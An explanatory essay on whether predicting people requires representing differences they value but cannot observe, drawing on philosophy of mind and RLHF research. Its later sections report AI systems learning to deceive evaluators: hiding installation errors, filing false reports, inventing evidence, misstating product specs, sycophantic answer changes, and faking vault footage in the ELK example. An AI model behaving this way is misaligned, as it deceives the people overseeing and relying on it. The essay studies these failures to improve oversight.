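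What people say about their values mostly helps with questions of the first kind. A model can predict that parents would not want their children to live among false friends without knowing whose friends are false. The experience machine surveys are an even clearer example, because respondents judged a description of a machine that didn't exist. A donor who pays $10 to have her well inspected shows that she cares whether it is broken. But she pays the same amount either way, so until the result arrives, a model can't tell from her payment whether the well is broken.

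Speech sometimes also reveals particular instances. A villager may complain online that the pump has run dry, or the contractor may boast to a friend about the report he faked. A model given those messages could learn which well is broken even if the donor never does. But this depends on someone knowing the truth and revealing it. If the villagers have no way to complain and the contractor is careful, the model may be able to predict exactly what would outrage the donors but not identify which of them have been cheated.

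## Valued differences that never change anyone's behavior

A careful contractor can hide a broken well, but an inspector could still find it. Philosophers and alignment researchers have described harder cases, in which people care which of two things is true even though the answer may never affect what they do. These cases are the strongest counterexamples to the first premise. In some of them, people's behavior reflects the general distinction but not which side of it is true in the particular case, while in others it may not reflect the distinction at all.

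### People one will never meet

Many people hope that strangers on the other side of the world are happy. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argued that this hope need not affect any of a person's choices, even if that person reasons perfectly.

His stand-in for a person is an ideal agent with a world model and a utility function *u*, which scores states of the world. The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose that *u* is a sum with one term for each variable in the model, *u* = *f*₁(*X*₁) + *f*₂(*X*₂) + …, and that the agent must choose between actions *a* and *b*, which affect only *X*₃. The difference in expected utility is then

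*E*[*f*₃(*X*₃) | *a*] − *E*[*f*₃(*X*₃) | *b*].

Every other term has the same expected value under both actions and cancels out. If *X*₇ is the happiness of a person in Mumbai, an agent that cares deeply about that person will make the same choice as an otherwise identical agent for which *f*₇ is always zero. If none of their choices ever affects *X*₇, the two agents will behave identically all their lives.

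The cancellation also explains how people can value things that their world models never compute. To choose well, a person needs to know only how her actions change the total utility, not the total itself. A computer program can define an infinite list by a rule and work out only the entries that someone asks for, which programmers call *lazy evaluation*. Wentworth thinks that people's world models work in much the same way. A woman in London has general knowledge about people and applies it to particular people only when she needs to answer a question about them. That knowledge covers the man in Mumbai, so her values do too, even if she never learns that he exists.

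A person's choices also depend on her estimates of what the world is like, which may be wrong. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide that the news has ignored. She would prefer an otherwise similar world without it, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks the two about the same. If she gives low ranks to worlds whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, the AI may conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news.

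These cases show less about predicting people in general than about predicting one person. The happiness of the man in Mumbai affects his own behavior, so a system that also has to predict him needs to represent it. The general concept of a stranger's happiness affects behavior too, because people say they care about strangers and would probably press a button that helped one. But whether this particular man is happy doesn't affect the behavior of the person who cares about him.

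Another of Wentworth's examples comes closer to a difference that leaves no trace. Some people pay to have their names engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. They would be unhappy if someone left their names off, but they might never find out. But the technician who left them off would still know and might tell someone.

### A ship beyond the horizon

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined people launching a ship at nearly the speed of light toward a distant supercluster of galaxies. By the time its passengers found a colony there, the expansion of the universe will have accelerated so much that they can never send a message back. The only reason to launch the ship is the happiness of the people who will live there, so the senders care whether the colony thrives or dies out, though they can never find out.

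Two states of the world could differ only in what happens to the colony after it has passed out of contact. Events there can no longer influence anything on Earth, so the two states are predictively equivalent, and a perfect predictor of people on Earth may merge them. The states would remain equivalent however long we waited, and even if we asked how the people who sent the colony would act if they learned the truth, as long as we consider only circumstances that could arise. The difference affects only the colonists' behavior, and nobody on Earth could check a forecast of that.

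The concept does affect the decision to launch. Launching makes sense only if the value the senders place on a thriving colony, multiplied by the probability that the colony thrives, is greater than the cost of the ship. People who spend $10 billion on a ship with an even chance of success show that they value a thriving colony at more than $20 billion. They would spend the same amount whatever later happened to the colony.

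Yudkowsky argued that there is still a fact to care about once the ship is out of reach, using the simpler case of a photon sent into the empty space between superclusters. We accept certain physical laws because they are the simplest ones that fit a great deal of evidence, and those laws imply that the photon continues to exist after we lose contact with it. To claim that it vanishes, we would have to add a law. He called the photon an "implied invisible", in contrast to an "additional invisible" such as a monster that eats it. *The Fabric of Real Things* explains how people can still refer to such a ship. They saw the shipyard that produced it, and familiar laws connect the ship they saw leave with the one beyond the horizon.

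By the same argument, a predictor might keep distinctions that make no difference to its predictions. Yudkowsky drew on Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction that measures a model's complexity by the length of its program and ignores the memory needed to run it. Once a program describes the laws that govern one galaxy, a billion more galaxies add nothing to its length, but a rule that deletes distant colonies would make it longer. If a system predicted people using general physics, its model would therefore imply that the colony exists.

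But a real system has limited memory, and a lazily evaluated model would compute nothing about the colony unless someone asked. Even then, the model could use only what was known about the ship before contact ended. It might give a sound probability that the colony thrived, but it could not determine whether the colony did.

### Consciousness

People who worry that a fish or an unresponsive patient may be suffering want to know whether being that fish or patient feels like anything. Philosophers call having such feelings *phenomenal consciousness*. Many people also think it is what makes life worth living.

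The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), described a "zombie twin" who is physically identical to him but has no experiences. The twin spends hours at a computer writing about the mysteries of consciousness, professes a love of deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists. Everything the twin does has a physical explanation, and because the two bodies work the same way, that explanation also covers everything Chalmers does.

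Chalmers claims that zombies are logically possible, but he does not believe they exist. He thinks laws of nature link experience to physical processes, so physical duplicates in our universe would have the same experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether zombies are logically possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many hold that they are at least conceivable, and some hold that they are possible.

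The zombie twin illustrates what Chalmers calls the *paradox of phenomenal judgment*, which arises from four claims:

1. Physical events have complete physical causes.
2. The physical facts settle what people judge and say about consciousness.
3. The physical facts do not logically settle whether anyone is conscious.
4. People know that they are conscious.

The first two claims imply that talk about consciousness has a purely physical explanation. Given the third, that explanation would hold whether or not anyone was conscious. Consciousness then plays no part in explaining why people say they are conscious, which is hard to reconcile with their knowing that they are. Chalmers thinks all four claims are probably true. He answers that people know about their experiences by having them, not through a chain of causes.

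If Chalmers is right, a system could predict what people say about consciousness without representing consciousness. He argues that someone who knew enough about a mind's structure could predict remarks such as "I feel conscious, in a way that no physical object could be". His example is a machine that can report what it perceives but has no access to its own circuits. If asked how it knows that there is a red tricycle in front of it, the machine would be more likely to say that it just sees the tricycle than to cite the state of its sensors. It might also ask why red looks the way it does. These remarks would have the same explanation whether or not the machine is conscious.

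The machine is a more practical problem for the first premise than the zombie. Physical duplicates with different experiences may never exist, but a machine could talk like a person without being physically similar, and people would still care whether it could suffer.

#### Whether experience causes the talk

The usual reply is that talk about experience must have a cause, just as people talk about water partly because there is water. Chalmers accepts that, generally, when people judge something truly and reliably, its truth helps to explain their judgment. In 1989, the physicist Avshalom Elitzur went further. He argued that because people make claims about consciousness, it must influence physical events, and the known laws of physics must be incomplete. If experience causes people's talk about it, a perfect predictor of that talk must represent every difference in experience that changes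 what they say.

The reply shows that the talk has some cause and that a perfect predictor must keep any differences in that cause that affect the talk, but it doesn't show that the cause is experience. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) sets out six views of how consciousness might be related to the processes that explain the talk. These views have different implications for a predictor that represents those processes.

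| How consciousness relates to the processes behind the talk | What a predictor of the talk would represent |
|---|---|
| No explanation of the talk can leave consciousness out | Too little, unless it also represents consciousness |
| Consciousness accompanies the processes but does not cause them | A sign of consciousness |
| Consciousness carries out the processes | Consciousness, but described only by what it does |
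| Consciousness does not exist | People's mistaken belief in it |
| Consciousness is a state that people introspect on, such as perception or attention | Consciousness |
| Consciousness is the introspective state that attributes experiences to oneself | Consciousness |

Chalmers considers the third view the most important option for people who think experience cannot be reduced to physical processes, and the fourth the most important for people who think it can. The predictor represents something real that people value under the third view, but under the fourth there is nothing real for it to represent.

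The paradox is also compatible with experience having effects. As Chalmers points out, a physicist could explain people's beliefs about tables entirely in terms of particles, without mentioning tables. The tables still cause the beliefs, because the particles make up the tables. Similarly, an explanation of people's talk about consciousness that never mentions consciousness might describe processes that consciousness carries out. Even if experience had no effects, it could still be real. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* argues that this kind of reasoning threatens only the justification for people's beliefs about experience.

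Yetter-Chappell (2016) argues in *There is No Paradox of Phenomenal Judgment* that the paradox seems to arise only because people combine a nonphysical view of experience with a physical view of thinking and of the subject who thinks. Her argument may defend the claim that people know their own experiences. But it doesn't imply that they would make different sounds, so it gives a predictor of speech nothing more to represent.

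How much of this distinction leaves no trace in behavior depends on which view of consciousness is right. If consciousness merely accompanies the processes that produce talk about it, it has no effect of its own on behavior. A predictor could at best represent a physical sign of consciousness, and would need to know the law linking the two to interpret that sign. *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* describes a dispute between Yudkowsky and Chalmers about a more extreme version of this problem. In Chalmers's view, even a superintelligent being that knew the position of every particle in a region would have to be told separately that the people there had experiences.

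The concept of consciousness leaves an obvious trace in behavior, since people write whole books about it. But Chalmers notes that his zombie twin may lack the full concept, because understanding the word may partly require having experiences. If so, a model could predict every sentence in those books with only the zombie's concept, and part of the full concept would leave no trace in behavior either.

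### Distinctions nobody has thought of

People now care about some distinctions that nobody could once have drawn. Wentworth mentions genetic engineering, which might not have fit a premodern thinker's world model. Many parents today would care whether their child's inherited traits arose by chance or from someone altering an embryo. A medieval parent never spoke of this difference or made a choice that depended on it, but she might have cared about it a great deal if someone could have explained it to her.

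Nobody can give a present-day example of a valued distinction that never changes anyone's behavior, because describing the distinction is itself behavior and readers will react to it. Such distinctions could still exist. Similarly, there are whole numbers that nobody has ever written down, since people have written down only finitely many, but writing one down as an example would stop it from being one. That argument proves that the numbers exist, whereas the only evidence for the distinctions is that people have discovered new things to care about in the past and have no reason to think they have finished.

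Economists have looked for signs of unawareness in people's choices. An event is "null" for someone if her choices ignore what she would receive if it happened. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, found that a person is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its opposite are null for her. A donor who is certain that her well is not radioactive ignores what a bet would pay if the well were radioactive, but considers what it would pay otherwise. If she has never heard of radioactivity, her choices ignore both payoffs.

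So a person's unawareness of an event can show in her bets, but only an observer who can already describe the event would know which bets to examine. Even then, the bets would not show how much the donor would care about radioactivity if she learned of it.

A difference of this kind can affect what people do long before anyone has a concept of it. Some serious diseases appear only in children who inherit a faulty copy of a gene from both parents. When two healthy parents each carry one faulty copy, each of their children has a one in four chance of the disease. Medieval couples who both carried one had no idea that they differed from their neighbors, but they cared for more sick children and buried more of them. A perfect predictor of their behavior would have had to distinguish them from other parents.

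If people would care about a distinction on reflection, then by definition they would respond if someone explained it to them. So the first premise, in its weakest form, is true even of valued distinctions that never change anyone's behavior. But records of what people have said and done don't contain these responses, so a model could predict them only by inferring them from other information.

### Extending known values to new cases

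de Font-Reaulx argues that a model can do this because human values have a structure. He presented the argument at a workshop on AI and moral philosophy in 2023, and it is the main reply to all the cases above.

He represents a person's values as a list of outcomes, each with a number for how she would judge the outcome if she encountered it. The list includes outcomes she has never thought about. Her behavior reveals only some of the numbers, and a model could match all of those and still be wrong about the rest. He calls this the *value generalization problem*. Statistics solve part of it, as when Spotify recommends a band to a listener who has never heard it. Statistics work less well for very personal situations, and they fail for events without precedent.

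People handle such cases easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He inferred this from the cousin's presumable wish to stay healthy and unhurt, not from watching him avoid scorpions.

His formula for such inferences starts from *r*(*o*), the value that a person places on outcome *o* for its own sake, and adds the value of the difference that *o* makes to other outcomes:

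*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ *Impact*(*o*, *x*ᵢ).

A simple version of the impact on one outcome *x* compares the expected value with and without *o*. After rearranging, it comes to

*Impact*(*o*, *x*) = [*V*(*x*) − *V*(not *x*)] × [*P*(*x* | *o*) − *P*(*x* | not *o*)].

His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want the flu. Suppose having the flu is 100 units worse for her than not having it, and she thinks the vaccine will cut her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. If she places no value on vaccination for its own sake, it is worth −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth 0.

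A model could also predict that Miriam will get the vaccine by recording that she likes being vaccinated. But that model would still predict that she would get it after a doctor told her she was immune, whereas a model of her reasons would not. This supports the argument from prediction, because a system that has to predict people in many circumstances benefits from representing why they value things.

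The method can also assign values to distinctions that nobody has drawn. Suppose some village pumps leach a metal that no one has studied, and that it raises a villager's risk of kidney disease from 5 to 30 percent. If a donor regards a case of kidney disease as 100 units worse than good health, the formula gives the metal a value of −100 × (0.30 − 0.05) = −25 for each villager. A model with information about the metal could predict the donor's objection before she had heard of the metal.

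De Font-Reaulx's formula uses the person's own probabilities, but the donor has none about the metal, so to make the prediction the model has to substitute the probabilities she would have if she were better informed. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should act on what people want or on what they would want with accurate beliefs. He gives the example of a person who smokes only because he thinks it is harmless.

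A larger gap is that the formula takes *r*(*o*) as given. It can extend what people value as a means to something else, but it can't derive anything new that they would value for its own sake. For example, it could predict that a medieval parent would welcome a genetic change that prevented a disease, but not whether, apart from any consequences, she would object to anyone designing a child.

A review posted below *The Pointers Problem* proposes a different way to extend values, with a similar limit. In that proposal, a person has a fixed basic ontology, and every richer theory of the world comes with a map from its states to the basic ones. Each new state gets the score of the basic state it maps to, so a distinction missing from the basic ontology can never matter in itself.

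If a woman helps the people she meets, a model might reasonably infer that she also values the happiness of a man in Mumbai whom she will never meet or affect. But that inference relies on his similarity to the people she helps. Her choices cannot confirm it, because they would be the same if she cared only about people she could affect.

Even when extension works perfectly, it gives a model only the concept. De Font-Reaulx can be sure that Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom without knowing whether there is one. Likewise, the metal has a value of −25 to the donor whether or not it is in her village's pump, and the colony is worth the same to its senders whether it thrives or fails. To learn whether the metal is in the pump, a model needs evidence such as a water sample or a record of who fell ill.

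## Differences people care about but cannot observe

Differences that people could detect but don't are far more common than differences nobody on Earth could ever detect, such as the fate of a colony beyond the cosmological horizon. For example, anyone could find out whether a village well works by trying the pump, but the donors usually don't because they live far away and inspections cost money. Such cases matter in practice because developers train AI systems on people's judgments of work that those people have only partly seen.

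### The observation map

An *observation map* is a function *O* from the state of the world to what a person sees of it. If a donor sees only a good report about a water well, *O* gives "good report" whether the well works or is broken.

Suppose people's behavior depends on the world only through what they see. Then *P*(*b* | *s*) = *f*(*b* | *O*(*s*)) for some function *f*. If two states look alike, so that *O*(*s*) = *O*(*s′*), it follows that

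*P*(*b* | *s*) = *f*(*b* | *O*(*s*)) = *f*(*b* | *O*(*s′*)) = *P*(*b* | *s′*).

The two states are predictively equivalent, so a perfect predictor of this behavior may merge them, however much people care which one is actual.

"What people see" has to include all the information that reaches anyone whose behavior the model predicts, including rumors, news of a scandal at another charity, and what the villager at the pump sees. The assumption fails when a hidden difference affects people directly, as a contaminant in their own water might. The result therefore applies most clearly to a system that predicts a narrow group of people who all see the same limited evidence.

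### Ratings that depend on appearances

People who rate the work of AI systems care about some differences they cannot observe. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common training method, people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the people comparing outputs see only part of what the system did.

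Let *s* now stand for a whole sequence of events, and let the *true return*, *G*(*s*), be its total value to the person judging it. In the standard model of these comparisons, a person who sees everything prefers *s* to *s′* with probability

σ(β(*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s′*))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better sequence. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so a full set of choice probabilities determines *G* up to an added constant. Adding the same constant to the value of every outcome doesn't change which outcome is best.

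A person who sees only *o* = *O*(*s*) has to guess the rest. The *belief matrix*, **B**, has a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of events, and its entry *B*(*s* | *o*) is the probability that the person gives to *s* after seeing *o*. Multiplying the matrix by the true return gives the expected value of each observation to that person:

(**B***G*)(*o*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*), summed over all *s*.

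The *apparent return* of a sequence is the return a person expects it to have, given what they see of it, *G*_obs(*s*) = (**B***G*)(*O*(*s*)). People's choices depend on apparent returns, so ordinary RLHF learns *G*_obs instead of the true return *G*. Two sequences that look the same to the person have the same apparent return, even if one is disastrous.

Suppose donors think that 90 percent of wells with good reports work, as do 20 percent of wells with bad reports. If a working well is worth 1 to them and a broken one 0, they will rate a well 0.9 after a good report and 0.2 after a bad one. A charity uses these ratings to train an AI system that manages its wells and files the reports. If the system keeps every well working but misfiles 5 percent of the reports as bad, the wells' true average value is 1, but their average rating is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. If it lets every well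 break and files only good reports, the true average value is 0, but the average rating rises to 0.9.

The gap exists because the donors don't know how the system behaves. Lang and colleagues note that if a person knew the system's exact policy (its rule for choosing actions) and reasoned perfectly about it, the average apparent return would equal the average true return. Donors who knew every well was broken would value a good report at 0.

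### Inflated appearances and costly proof

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a better one. The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent return falls short of its true return, or zero if it doesn't.

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent return.
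- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower average true return.

Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It compares a policy that only appears best with one that is actually best but does not appear so. The policy that only appears best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A policy's average apparent return minus its average true return equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the policy that appears best than for the one that is truly best, because the policy that appears best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return. That policy must therefore have a higher overestimation error, which makes it deceptively inflated, or a lower underestimation error, which makes it overjustified.

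The system that files good reports on broken wells shows deceptive inflation. It would show overjustification if it filmed each working well, in a way that nobody could fake, at a cost of 0.05 per well. Donors who see the film are certain that the well works, so the apparent return rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but the true return falls from 1 to 0.95. The donors would rather have spent the filming money on water. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting going over last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

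In their main examples, an AI system installs software and the evaluator reads a log. In one, the system can suppress error messages when it installs CUDA, a package for programming graphics chips. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the system hid a failed installation or never attempted one. An evaluator who rarely suspects hidden errors will rate that log above one that shows an error message, so the system learns to hide its errors. In the other example, a successful installation of NumPy, a library for numerical work, leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of missing messages, the system learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would prefer not to read.

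### What ratings leave undetermined

RLHF goes wrong here partly because it treats the evaluator as seeing everything. Lang and colleagues asked how much one could learn about people's values by accounting for their beliefs correctly. Suppose the designers know **B** exactly and have unlimited comparisons. Theorem 5.2 states that a return function fits all the comparisons if and only if it has the form

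*G* + *G′* + *c*,

where *c* is a constant and *G′* belongs to a set that they call the *ambiguity*. To belong to it, *G′* must meet two conditions. It must average to zero under the person's beliefs after every possible observation (**B***G′* = 0), and it must be a return that one could get by assigning a value to each single state and adding up those values over time.

In the well example, suppose each of the four states has its own value, since donors may mind a broken well more when someone has lied to them about it. If a working well with a good report is worth 1 and a broken one 0, a good report is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the values are 2 and −9, it is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0.9, so the ratings would be identical. More generally, adding any number *t* to the value of the working well and subtracting 9*t* from that of the broken one leaves every rating unchanged.

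A system therefore can't learn from the donors' feedback how bad a hidden failure is to them. Replacing a hidden failure with a working well is worth 1 unit under the first pair of values and 11 under the second. If the repair takes 5 units, the system should make it only under the second pair. Even with exact information about which wells are broken, it could not determine from the donors' ratings whether they would want the repair.

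The same problem arises in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system was set to suppress errors, so the designers can infer only an average value for the two cases from the evaluator's choices. A return function that gives an enormous reward for success with errors suppressed would fit every choice, and a system trained on it would hide errors even though its designers had modeled the evaluator correctly. In the NumPy example, the ambiguity contains only zero, so the comparisons determine the return.

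Lang and colleagues tested both methods with a simulated evaluator in four settings, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four. In one, the evaluator was 90 percent confident that silence meant NumPy had installed successfully, and the system learned to skip the installation. The method that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs chose the best action in three settings. In the fourth, it still hid errors because the ambiguity allowed it to. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since the ambiguity was present there too.

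No one would know a real person's belief matrix exactly. By Theorem 5.4, if there is no ambiguity and the assumed matrix is off by a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to ρ. But the bound becomes looser when different observations lead people to nearly the same beliefs. It also doesn't help with the wells when each state has its own value, because the ambiguity then remains even if the matrix is exactly right.

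### Modeling what people believe

People don't actually assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a well works or a program contains a security flaw. Each feature ω has a value *R*(ω) to the person. If λ(*s*) lists how strongly each feature is really present in *s*, and ε(*o*) lists how strongly the person believes each one to be present after seeing *o*, then

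- the true return is Σ λ_ω(*s*) *R*(ω), and
- the person's rating is Σ ε_ω(*o*) *R*(ω), with both sums over all features.

The same values appear in both formulas, so it may be possible to infer them from ratings and then apply them to what really happened. In an early RLHF experiment, for example, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and rated it well. Someone who knew about this mistake could conclude that the evaluators valued grasping, and reward only real grasps.

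This way of describing values can remove the ambiguity about the wells. If donors care only whether a well works, a broken well is equally bad with either report. The gap between their ratings of good and bad reports is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 times the gap in value between a working and a broken well. With values of 1 and 0, the ratings would differ by 0.7, and with values of 2 and −9, by 7.7. The donors' reactions to failures they suspect therefore reveal how bad they consider hidden failures, even though they observe nothing new. If they also mind being lied to, the calculation gives the wrong answer for hidden failures.

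Lang and Forré illustrate both possibilities with programs whose relevant features are security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator rates four programs, one of which has a security flaw that she misses. Since she never believes that a flaw is present, her ratings are consistent with her placing any value on flaws, even a positive one, and a system trained on them might learn to add flaws. Suppose she also rates a fifth program, which has a flaw she notices but otherwise looks to her just like the program whose flaw she missed. The difference between those two ratings gives the value she places on a flaw, and the designers can then penalize the one she missed.

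Their Theorem 2.11 generalizes this by showing that the ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every possible sequence are a weighted sum of the feature lists that the evaluator believes after various observations. In practice, she must sometimes notice each kind of problem that can occur, but she doesn't have to catch every instance.

Knowledge about the person's values can substitute for some of this evidence. In another example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid with a button in one square, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below, so she can't tell the rows apart. Her feedback leaves an ambiguity if pressing the button can have different values in mirror-image positions, but designers can remove it by assuming that she values mirror images equally.

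#### What the AI's ontology must contain

Designers don't have a list of the features in a person's ontology, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a capable AI model instead. This works if a single linear map Ψ converts both the AI's description of events into the human features and a simulation of the evaluator's beliefs, expressed in the AI's features, into her actual beliefs. The AI's features must also leave no ambiguity of their own.

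The first of these requirements is close to the conclusion of the argument from prediction. If the AI's description does not distinguish a working well from a broken one, no such map can recover a human feature that separates them. Lang and Forré assume that a sufficiently capable model will contain what is needed. They acknowledge that this is demanding, since people may care whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is correct, and only a vastly superhuman model could tell. Their proposal would benefit from a model that keeps the distinctions people value, but it gives no reason to think that learning to predict people would produce one.

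They call simulating the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part. The AI would have to describe events as she understands them, even where she is mistaken. They suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, using an earlier and less capable version of it, or starting with tasks where neither the person nor the AI has access to the missing information. The work is theoretical, and they leave testing these suggestions to others.

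### Evaluators short of time

Two outputs may also look alike because nobody has time to examine them closely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with 3 minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes per program. Readers without time limits had already determined the correct answers, and an extensive set of tests checked the programs.

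| Task and training reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, up from 540), so they had not become lazier. The model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

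But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports serious flaws in the training setup. The code for the question-answering task cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward models received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

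In Chandna and colleagues' replication of the original setup, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their results make the 2024 figures weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. But the flaw is a clear case of a limited observation map, because a reward model that was never given the story might be unable to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

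A similar difficulty arises when a user questions a model's answer and the model changes it. The model may have found a mistake or given in to please the user. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these look the same from outside, although the value of human oversight depends on which happened. A tester can tell them apart by challenging answers known to be correct, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't.

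### When merged distinctions return

A predictor may need to represent a distinction it could once safely ignore when people can observe more. Suppose the charity installs a meter on each pump that shows donors whether water is flowing and is right 95 percent of the time. A donor with a good report who sees "no flow" will lower her probability that the well works from 90 to about 32 percent, and one who sees "flow" will raise it to about 99 percent. If a working well is worth 1 and a broken one 0, the average apparent return was 0.9 for both before the meter, and is now about 0.96 for a working well and 0.36 for a broken one. A model that predicts the donors' ratings therefore has to separate them.

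The meter also helps to show how much the donors care. Donors who don't care about the reading itself will value a good report with a "no flow" reading at about 0.32 if a working well is worth 1 to them and a broken one 0, but at about −5.5 if those values are 2 and −9. Even an imperfect meter therefore removes the ambiguity that good reports alone left.

Time can reveal a difference that people could not observe at first, just as an instrument can. News of sick children may reach donors years after a good report, so representing the distinction is more useful for a model that predicts further ahead.

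*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging outcomes later would improve training. Chatbots advised shoppers, played by a larger language model, on products whose full details only the chatbots could see. When the larger model rated the service immediately after each conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper needed when neither did.

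In the other condition, the shopper saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement, before giving a rating. Satisfaction and real value rose together, and the chatbot in the television example told the shopper that no option had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues also found improvements in a study with human participants. They argue that the simulated outcomes need not be perfectly accurate, as long as the chatbot cannot influence those outcomes through what it tells the shopper.

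However, the simulator has to represent the relevant distinction. If it treated working and broken wells as the same, it would predict the same future for both, and the donors couldn't tell from the prediction whether a well worked. The method also can't help with a difference that no later outcome reveals.

Sometimes it takes centuries to find evidence of a difference. In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, just like Earth except that its rivers and oceans contain a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone understood the chemistry of water, people on the two planets would have used the word "water" in the same way and could not have told the liquids apart. Putnam argued that the word nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

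Putnam made a similar point about gold. If a metal had passed every test available to Archimedes but would fail a modern one, it would not have been gold, and Archimedes would have been wrong to call it that. Putnam's subject was meaning, but the example also applies to value. An ancient buyer who paid for gold wanted gold, and would have felt cheated to learn that she had something else, even if no one alive could have told her. A system could have predicted buyers in her time perfectly without distinguishing the two metals, but it would have needed the distinction to do the same for buyers after chemists had developed better tests.

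Some philosophers reply that before modern chemistry, "water" covered any liquid that looked and behaved like water. On their view, people in 1750 would not have been wrong to call XYZ "water", and the difference began to matter only when someone could describe it. But if Putnam is right, a model could predict every sentence people spoke in 1750 without representing the distinction that determines what those sentences were about and whether they were true.

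## Predicting what people would say and knowing what is true

A system may represent a difference that people can't see and still not tell them about it. If it learned to answer questions from people's own answers, it may give the answers people would give, including their mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described how this could happen in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, and researchers now call the problem ELK.

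### The guarded diamond

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but the machinery that defends it is too complicated for them to operate, so they build an AI system to do it. The system works as follows:

1. A *predictor* takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and a second model learns to predict their judgments.
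3. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose forecast scores best.

A powerful search may find actions after which the diamond is gone but the footage still looks perfect, such as putting a fake in its place. More cameras would help only until the search found a way to fake their footage too. Christiano and colleagues instead add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

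Developers can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does, including some clumsy tampering. They then hope a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones correctly.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the owners each reason with a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The owners' network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

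Let *z* be the predictor's description of what happens, and *O*(*z*) the part that a person would see, meaning the footage and the list of actions. Two reporters could emerge from training:

- The *direct translator* computes *T*(*z*). It converts the predictor's variables into the owners' variables, in this case by finding the points that contain the diamond, and answers from the result.
- The *human simulator* computes *H*(*O*(*z*)). It takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer.

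| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
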